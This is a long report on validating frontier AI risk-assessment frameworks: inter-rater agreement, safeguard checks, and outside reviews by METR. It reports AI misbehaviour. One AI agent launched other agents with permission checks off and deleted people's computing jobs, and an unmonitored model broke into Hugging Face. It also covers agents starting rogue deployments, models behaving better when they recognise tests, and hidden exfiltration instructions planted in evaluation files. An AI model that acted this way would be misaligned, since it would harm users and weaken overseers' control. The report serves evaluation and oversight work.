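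Assessors who know that a file contains errors will look harder than usual, so the trial will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Larkspur could instead tell them only that some files each year will contain planted errors. One person must keep the full list and remove every error afterwards, since a false filter rate left in a file could be used to support a real release. The trial would still cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant.

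### Comparing separate teams

Two teams may reach different results from the same evidence. Larkspur gives two teams the same fifty cases, each a file on one model and one risk. The teams separately judge whether the model in each case has crossed the threshold.

| | Team B: crossed | Team B: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: crossed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Team A: not crossed | 4 | 34 | 38 |
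| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 cases, or 84%. But most models haven't crossed a threshold, so the teams would often agree by luck. If each team had picked its twelve cases at random, both would have said "crossed" in about 6% of cases (0.24 × 0.24) and "not crossed" in about 58% (0.76 × 0.76), for a total of about 64%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

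kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.635) ÷ (1 − 0.635) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Larkspur's teams scored a little over 0.5, but with only fifty cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

In the table, at least one team found a crossed threshold in sixteen cases, and the other team disagreed in eight of them. So for half of the models that might be dangerous, the safeguards would depend on which team did the assessment.

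Raw agreement can hide even worse results. If each team had found only four crossed thresholds, with none in common, the teams would still agree on 42 of the 50 cases, but never that a model was dangerous. Kappa would be slightly below zero.

Larkspur's next step is to read the eight disputed files. Perhaps five of the disputes are about whether a break-in counts when testers had to restart a crashed tool halfway through. Larkspur can write a rule for that, but it then has to try the rule on new cases, because settling the five disputes it was written for doesn't show that it works on others. Until agreement improves, Larkspur could apply the stricter safeguards whenever either team finds that a threshold was crossed. In this trial, that would mean applying them in sixteen cases instead of twelve, a modest added burden.

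When two teams contradict each other about the same model, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement is less conclusive, because it would make the result reliable but not necessarily valid.

### How well people agree about harm

People agree much less when they have to judge how likely or severe a harm is than when they have a countable threshold to apply, as Larkspur's teams did. In 2024, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues tested *Farsight*, a tool that helps people who build applications on language models imagine what could go wrong. Their 42 participants produced 989 possible harms. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the study, then judged the harms without knowing which tool each participant had used. Each harm went to three raters, who marked on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that it was severe.

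The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so agreement was hardly better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the raters weren't just one step apart. For the harm that a faulty summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters gave scores of 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' backgrounds shaped their answers, and they doubt that more or better raters would remove the disagreement. The study probably understates how well assessors at a frontier developer would do. Its raters saw short descriptions of everyday applications, whereas a developer's assessors have test results, threat models and weeks to discuss them.

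Even so, some developers still use verbal ratings such as "very low" for their most important conclusions. Before relying on such ratings, a developer could ask two teams to rate the same evidence separately, in words and as a yearly probability. Comparing the probabilities would reveal any disagreement hidden by the words, such as when both teams write "low" but one means one in a hundred and the other one in a hundred thousand.

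### Joint tests by governments

The international network of national AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises to try out testing methods, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third was about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the models' scores were secondary.

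Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's half consisted of 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some asked the agent outright to do something harmful, and others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send away private data. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Human annotators then made their own judgements, and the organisers calculated how often the humans and the judging models disagreed.

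This "discrepancy rate" is useful to any developer that uses models to grade its tests, but it may make the judging models look better than they are. The annotators could see the models' verdicts before giving their own, which probably made them agree more often. If a human rated a fraud as partly carried out and the model rated it as completed, both counted as "fail" and therefore as agreement. The organisers also left out cases that the humans found impossible to assess, and they didn't correct for chance agreement. Larkspur could copy the design but hide the models' verdicts until the humans had finished, and also report kappa to correct for chance.

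The institutes also did not each repeat the tests independently. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks and sent the others guides for annotating the results, although France and South Korea tested some variations themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the roles of the network's ten members in all three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, but they found no record of it running a model. They conclude that the exercise doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself. To measure how far institutes agree, at least two of them would have to run the same tests separately and compare results.

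The exercises improved with practice. The second used one judging model, and the organisers added another for the third so that they could compare the two.

Neither these exercises nor the studies by Kim and Wang and their colleagues tested a frontier developer's framework. Larkspur can copy their methods, and their results give it reason to expect disagreement, but they don't show how often two teams at OpenAI or Google would agree that a model had crossed a threshold.

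### Checking that the safeguards are on

All five trials could go well even if the assessment rests on a false statement. If Larkspur's file wrongly states that filters cover all of L3's traffic, two separate teams will both believe it and agree perfectly, so someone has to check the running system.

Such an error can last for months, as it did with Anthropic's biology filters. The company introduced the filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors help train the models by conversing with them and rating them. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers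 it worries about.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious requests. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from people paid to attack the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

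Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were off, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. Because of the gap, Anthropic raised the rating to low in August. No attack had proved the first rating wrong, but the evidence for it was weaker than Anthropic had believed. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist, which Mowshowitz considers the right concern.

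A small unprotected route can account for most of the total risk. On Larkspur's cautious figures, its safeguards let through 1.25% of attempts, which gives a yearly risk of one in 800. If a tenth of all attempts used a contractor platform with no filters, about 11% of attempts would get through and the yearly risk would rise to about one in 90, which better filters elsewhere would hardly reduce.

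*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates questions on which experts have no consensus from failures to do what they already agree on. The filter gap was the second kind, since nobody at Anthropic thought the contractors' traffic should be unprotected. Such failures should be among the easiest to prevent, because a developer can look for them without settling any scientific dispute.

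Larkspur can start by listing every route to L3, including staff tools, contractors, outside testers and old systems that nobody has shut down. Each morning, a program can then test every route by sending a few requests that the filters should block and checking that they were blocked and logged. Blocking and logging need separate switches, so that one setting can't disable both. Anyone who turns off a safeguard for a good reason should have to give a name and an end date, after which it comes back on automatically.

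An unusually long period without flags should also trigger an alert. Anthropic's later search flagged about 25 conversations a week on average, so a working log would probably have recorded something most weeks. The filters might have flagged different conversations, and attacks by paid testers tend to come in bursts, so one week without flags would be weak evidence that the log had failed. Two months without any would have been very suspicious, but only someone counting that platform's flags separately would have noticed, because flags from other traffic would have hidden the gap in a company-wide total.

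Filters and other safeguards can fail unnoticed, as OpenAI found when a model it wasn't monitoring broke into Hugging Face. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent at Anthropic that launched other agents with permission checks switched off, because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. Monitoring didn't cover the new agents, and staff discovered the problem only when one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Mowshowitz reports that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic noticed the error while investigating something else.

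Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls that would stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls are safer than relying on people to remember a setting, but they could also be off, so they need the same daily test. Larkspur can tie the test results to its release record. If a test request gets through on any route, Larkspur would suspend its approval of L3 for that route until an engineer has fixed the fault and someone else has repeated the test.

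## Feedback from users and outside reviewers

Larkspur's own staff designed its trial runs, so the trials will tend to miss problems that nobody at the company has thought of. The framework's users can point out some of these, but others will become apparent only when someone with no stake in the release reads the evidence.

### Whose feedback to collect

| Who | What they can see that the framework's authors can't | What Larkspur might learn |
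|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, who run the tests | Where the instructions force them to guess | Testers disagree about whether a break-in counts if an error message gave L3 a hint |
| Safeguard engineers | How the filters behave on live systems | Staff turn off logging at busy times because it slows the service |
| Domain experts | Whether the threat model resembles the real world | Water utility staff can often reopen the valves by hand |
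| Decision makers | Whether the report helps them decide | The chief executive can't tell which result would justify a refusal |
| Auditors | Whether the records support the conclusion | Nobody saved the settings for one of the tests |
| Regulators | How other companies handle the same risk | A rival runs the same test with security staff on watch |

A single comment can change how strong the safeguards need to be. In the original threat model, a gang that reaches the control systems has a 10% chance of shutting off the water and keeping it off. Suppose a former water engineer says that 2% is more realistic, because staff would reopen the valves by hand. L3 then adds a fifth as much risk, and the safeguards need to stop 95% of attempts instead of 99%. Larkspur should check this estimate with other utilities, because it favors the company and some utilities may have nobody on site at night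 to reopen the valves.

Larkspur should also consider what each person is in a position to know. If the sales team complains that assessments take too long, that is good evidence about the burden of the framework, but not about whether the threshold is in the right place. General satisfaction is also a poor measure, since many people would be happy with a framework that never delayed anything.

### How to collect it

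In a think-aloud session, someone uses the framework and describes their thoughts while an observer takes notes without helping. Larkspur gives its chief executive the risk report on L3 and asks her to think aloud as she reaches a decision. She reads that the risk could be as high as one in 800 per year, takes this to be the chance over the model's whole life, and moves on. A questionnaire would not have revealed the mistake, because she thought the report was clear.

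A few sessions are enough to find common problems. If a badly worded rule would confuse three in ten users, five sessions have an 83% chance of exposing it. If the rule would confuse only one in twenty, the chance falls to 23%, and Larkspur would need 59 sessions to raise it to 95%.

In structured interviews, everyone is asked the same questions in the same order, so that Larkspur can compare the answers. Questions about particular events, such as "When did you last skip a step, and why?", will reveal more than general ones such as "Is the framework useful?" The interviewer shouldn't be the framework's author or the interviewee's manager, because staff may soften their criticism in front of either.

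A log of disputed judgements is more likely to reveal rarer problems. Whenever two people disagree about how to apply a rule, one of them records the rule, both readings and how they settled the matter. After six months, Larkspur's log contains fourteen disputes about what counts as a break-in and three about when an update needs a full assessment. But the update rule has the higher rate of disagreement. Staff disagreed in three of the four cases where they applied it, compared with 7% of the 200 cases where they applied the break-in rule.

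Larkspur then needs to record what it did about each comment, including those it rejected, and who decided and why. Without a record, the company may repeatedly dismiss the same objection for different reasons. When it rewrites a rule, it should test the new wording on people who never saw the old one, because the person who complained has since learned what the rule was meant to say and would probably understand either version.

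### A tool that users changed

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) used feedback from users to add assessment criteria to RiskLens, a tool that helps teams assess a new AI product by finding past AI incidents that might recur in it. The first version compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. The researchers asked 21 people familiar with AI to try the tool. After participants pointed out missing considerations, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards, legal jurisdiction and the vulnerable groups affected.

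A language model acting as judge preferred the original tool's recommendations to those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and the expanded tool's in 91.4%. The increase doesn't establish that the feedback improved the tool, because the researchers had also changed the judge's criteria to reflect what participants said. The judge therefore marked the expanded tool partly on qualities the researchers had just added, and the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Showing both versions' recommendations to new users, without telling them which was which, would be a more convincing test.

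Larkspur can copy the way Tang and colleagues turned comments into criteria, but other parts of the study are less applicable. The products came from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. The tool draws on 2,034 recorded incidents, whereas severe harms from frontier models have few precedents. Familiarity with AI also doesn't qualify someone to judge an attack on a water utility.

### A survey of 272 experts

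For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to collect judgements from 272 experts in late 2025. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the chance to revise removes disagreements caused only by misreading a question. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 AI risks for likelihood and severity, and judged who was most vulnerable to each and who should deal with it.

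The experts' written comments revealed a flaw in the survey. One item asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale fitted it, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk, which the numbers alone would not have shown. The researchers left the item out of their main chart.

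The scale also seems to have a gap. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, a "severe" financial loss goes up to $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one starts above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category. A think-aloud session with an expert considering such a loss would probably have revealed this.

On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards. Larkspur can't use this figure to assess L3, because it covers AI worldwide and, as the researchers note, summarises beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The procedure is more useful, because Larkspur could ask eight experts how much L3 adds to a gang's chance of success, circulate their reasons anonymously and ask again. If one expert still says 0.01% and another 1%, the gap probably doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

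### What outside reviewers can check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, robustness means testing the same claims by different methods, and supplementation means providing skills or staff the developer lacks.

| Review | What the assessor does for Larkspur | What it can miss |
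|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Repeats the forty break-ins with the same instructions | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Confirmation by methodology review | Asks whether the break-ins resemble an attack on a utility | Mistakes that testers made when running the test |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Follows the argument from the results to the release decision | False statements in the evidence |
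| Robustness | Attacks the safeguards with methods of its own | Weaknesses that take longer to find than the assessor has |
| Supplementation | Provides a water engineer to help design the test | Faults in the assessor's own work |

Repeating every test is expensive, so, according to the Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. At Larkspur, L3 Lite's score of fifteen break-ins would be a good result to check first. A methodology review is most useful early, while testers can still change the design. Larkspur should also avoid asking an engineer who helped design a test to confirm later that it was sound.

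The Forum represents developers, and in its account developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. A developer could therefore commission many reviews of its strongest evidence and none of its weakest. Larkspur can guard against this by letting the assessor choose at least some of the claims to examine.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and its reviews are the best-documented series of their kind. The four reviews cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, and the automation of research.

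| Date | Subject | Did METR agree about the risk? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, low | Anthropic may have been too confident that monitoring would reveal harmful reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, very low but not negligible | The model may have behaved better because it recognised tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Yes, very low | The report's evidence didn't support its conclusion |
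| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of 15 July | Yes, low | Anthropic may already have crossed a warning threshold |

For the first review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique by its Stress-Testing Team and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR found the evidence reasonably complete but questioned the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim didn't cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, so a model might act on bad aims without much visible thought. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

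In March, METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident in the overall rating because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In both cases, METR agreed partly because of facts that might not hold for a later model. The argument based on the model's limited abilities would be weaker for a more capable model, and evidence that a launch was uneventful isn't available to anyone who has to decide before the launch.

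### The May review

METR's May review covered a section of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

One of the main problems was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

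An invented survey at Larkspur shows how much each fault can matter. The company asks ten researchers whether L3 could replace a junior colleague. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank. If Larkspur counts the blank as a no, it has zero yeses out of ten, and at 95% confidence up to 26% of all such researchers might say yes. The correct count, zero out of nine, raises this limit only to 28%. If the researcher who left the blank would have said yes, the limit would be 39%.

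The small sample therefore weakens the result more than the miscount does. But nobody knows why the tenth person didn't answer, and counting a missing answer as a no can only make the result more reassuring. A reader who finds such an error also has reason to wonder how carefully the company checked everything else.

METR objected to the argument as well as the data, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do the research alone, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. By November, this acceleration was the main question about Anthropic's models.

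METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

METR published two versions of the review, one covering the report as METR received it and the other covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first to readers, which is sensible because a review of the corrected report alone would not have shown how weak the original was.

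### A right answer on poor grounds

Anthropic's rating was probably right, but the evidence that persuaded METR came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6. The delay did no harm because the model was not dangerous in this way. If it had been, the February report could still have offered a small survey and a reassuring rating, and a disaster might later have revealed the danger.

The survey was supposed to give outsiders evidence they could check. A defender of Anthropic could plausibly reply that people who worked with Opus 4.6 every day may have had good reasons, not all of them in the report, to think it couldn't do their jobs, but outsiders can't check the unpublished reasons.

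Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether a report's conclusion is right and whether its evidence supports that conclusion. If Larkspur recorded only the first judgment, all four of METR's reviews would count as successes for Anthropic. The May review is a clear failure on the second. The second judgment better predicts how the company's procedure will work on its next model, because that model may be more dangerous while the survey stays the same.

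### The November review

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought these models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The two views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning that a model should reach before the risk becomes high.

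In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that would meet the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which could compare the two versions because it had read both, calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

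METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the following months. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence was a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

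The threshold of two falls inside each of these ranges, so the published figures can't show whether Anthropic was above or below it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this uncertainty from its summary, which was that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Some readers drew a firmer conclusion. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, four days before the company said so. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

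Anthropic's policy depends on what the company itself observes or expects, so a reviewer who finds it plausible that a model crosses a threshold can criticise the company's judgement but can't say that the company broke a rule.

### What reviewers may see and publish

The evidence a reviewer sees limits the quality of the review, and readers can check only what the reviewer is allowed to publish. The terms for access and publication varied widely across four of METR's engagements in 2026.

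| Engagement | What METR received | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information from four companies | Leave without public notice; redact or anonymise its own information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
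| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Automated research, November | Scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staff interviews | Decline requests for information; redact anything that wasn't public |

METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. But a company that can edit a reviewer's summary can influence it even if the reviewer approves the final text.

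A company's formal powers over a review are a poor guide to how much readers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the work but made no redactions, and that Anthropic's feedback did not change the conclusions. In November, METR controlled its own conclusions but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The October review relied on a single document, while the November assessment drew on much more sensitive material, so the reviewer had better access in November but readers saw less evidence.

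Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the redactions. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

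Under the November terms, METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers could then give less weight to conclusions based on evidence they could not see.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the ability, a reason to try and a chance of success, and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop.

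METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what private information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response.

METR was unusually open about the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. The public report names four participants, but readers can't know whether a fifth saw its private results and withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

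METR also marked redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. Each omission may have been reasonable, but a reviewer that needs a company's future cooperation has a motive to judge such claims irrelevant.

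### Working inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators and began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic said evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate its models. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors a month after Anthropic's update.

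According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one. The categories would limit the company more if someone else settled disputes about them.

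Working on the company's equipment may also reduce the risk of leaks, because every outside reviewer who keeps copies of a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

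Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the report's misalignment assessment. A model may well spot errors in a long document, but a misaligned one would have a reason to approve a finding that it was safe. The model's criticisms can therefore be useful, but its approval should be given no weight.

When Larkspur hires a reviewer, it could put these points in the contract:

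- The reviewer chooses which claims to examine and can ask for any evidence about them.
- The reviewer writes down its conclusions before Larkspur sees a draft.
- Larkspur can redact only listed kinds of information, and a third person settles disputes.
- The published review marks every redaction and explains whether the conclusions depend on it.
- If either side ends the review early, both must say so publicly.

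### Should governments make testing compulsory?

Nearly all the access described here was voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't give those assessors the right to test models. A government with that right could examine a company that had refused to take part, and could read what the company had redacted.

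In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's November assessment but accepts them as a condition of getting it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) He similarly proposes that the US Congress subpoena the full version, along with whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject. This would deal with much of the company's objection to publication, because legislators could read the evidence without showing it to rival developers. But unlike a compulsory test, which could take place before a release, a subpoena produces documents after the fact.

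One objection is that nobody yet knows what the tests should be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it, but companies seldom make clear claims and scientists don't yet have an accepted way to check them. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards by debating it. Introducing an official pass mark too early could give a weak test more authority than it deserves, and developers would then train their models to pass it.

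Testers are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could do such work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare. EconoTimes reports similar concerns from Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, who said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are testing and may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. She added that a weaker model with better software around it may outperform a stronger one. A government office that tested only the model, without that software, could therefore clear a dangerous product.

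Government testers would also have their own interests. Some of the agencies best able to judge whether a model can break into a hardened system carry out such attacks themselves, and they might prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret.

These objections are stronger against a law that requires every model to reach a fixed score than against one that requires developers to give a qualified assessor access to the evidence and let them ask questions and publish a conclusion. METR's May review found, without an official pass mark, that a survey was too small and that someone had miscounted an answer. Compulsory access would still require enough skilled people, good security and a way to settle disputes over redactions, but it could begin before scientists agree on the right test.

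The assessors would also need funding that doesn't give the funder control over them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic knows more than most about what such evaluators need, but it would also be one of the companies they examine, so a government should also consult the evaluators before adopting the proposal.

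## Deciding whether a framework is ready for use

Larkspur now has a reviewed text, results from trial runs, and comments from users and outsiders. Someone has to judge whether this evidence is strong enough to justify using the framework to decide which models go on sale.

### What a claim of readiness asserts

Calling a framework ready means claiming that the people who will actually use it can make valid and repeatable judgements with it, for a stated range of models and risks. For example, Larkspur might claim that its own assessment team can use version 5 of the framework to decide, within four weeks, whether the risk of an attack on a water supply is low enough to sell access to a model. The claim would cover only models that complete no more than thirty of the forty practice break-ins.

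The claim doesn't cover biological weapons, published weights or a model that completes thirty-eight break-ins. It also doesn't imply that any particular model is safe, since a framework that is ready for use may well show that L4 is too dangerous to sell.

Kim and colleagues distinguish usability, which is how easy a procedure is for its intended users, from effectiveness, which is the extent to which anyone can show that using it causes the desired result, such as finding problems. A one-page checklist can be very usable but quite ineffective. Showing effectiveness requires a comparison with people working without the framework. Larkspur's assessors found seventeen of twenty planted errors with the framework, but if similar staff would have found sixteen without it, the framework accounts for only one more.

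### Readiness levels from NASA

Engineers have long used technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first scale in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to machine learning and added a level zero for theoretical work. The table paraphrases some of the paper's levels alongside those in a NASA chart, *Technology Readiness Levels*.

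| Level | Space technology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Small experiments on sample data |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | A proof of concept works on real data |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The code is good enough for a product |
| 8 | The complete system passes its tests | The final version works under expected conditions, including in trials beside the live system |
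| 9 | The system has succeeded in real missions | The system is in use, with continuous monitoring |

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) also adapts the scale, in this case for autonomous systems, and lists other versions for manufacturing, algorithms and commercialisation.

Much of this applies to a risk assessment framework. Each level requires evidence from more realistic conditions than the last, and the group of reviewers grows from a single research leader to everyone with a stake in the system. Lavin and colleagues also rate a system at the level of its least mature part. By that standard, Larkspur's framework isn't ready if the chief executive misreads the report on its break-in tests, even if the tests are excellent.

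They also keep a card for each technology. Their example, a system for inspecting brain tissue, is at level 4. According to its card, a change of imaging source will require retraining the model, and nobody has validated the system for other diseases. A similar card for Larkspur's framework would show which models and risks the trials covered.

Level 9, the top of the scale, fits frameworks poorly. To complete it, a NASA technology needs "documented mission operational results", according to the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008). The space shuttle's fuel cells met that standard by generating electricity in flight. A framework succeeds when a catastrophe doesn't happen, which is much weaker evidence that it works. Larkspur would need about 30,000 years without a successful attack to show at 95% confidence that the risk is below its tolerance of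 one in ten thousand per year.

Under NASA's levels, a proven design also stays proven. If an engineer suggests a major improvement to a fuel cell, the new idea starts at level 1 and the old design stays at level 9. But an AI risk framework can become unfit for use even if nobody edits it, because the models it has to assess keep changing. Unlike a fuel cell, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The timescales differ too. NASA describes the rise of a noise-reducing edge for jet engines through the levels as "almost meteoric", and it took about seven years. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than half that time.

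People at NASA still needed help applying the readiness levels forty years after Sadin's first scale. After an agency-wide study in 2014, NASA began collecting clarifications on how to interpret them. A rating from one to nine is therefore of little use without the evidence behind it.

### Six grades of evidence

The six grades below were devised for this report and are not an established standard. They apply the idea of readiness levels to the reviews and trials available to a developer. The pass marks are suggestions, and a company facing worse harms should choose stricter ones.

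| Grade | Evidence required | Pass mark | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete text | All the necessary elements, an action for every possible result and a named person or body for every decision | Nothing missing | "We have a complete set of written rules" |
| 2. Paper review passed | Two readers who didn't write the rules apply them separately to sample cases | The same action in all of 30 cases | "Different people read our rules the same way" |
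| 3. Rehearsed | The real users work through invented and old cases that contain planted errors | On time; all of 29 serious errors found; objections to no more than one in ten sound claims | "Our staff can do the work and catch most serious errors" |
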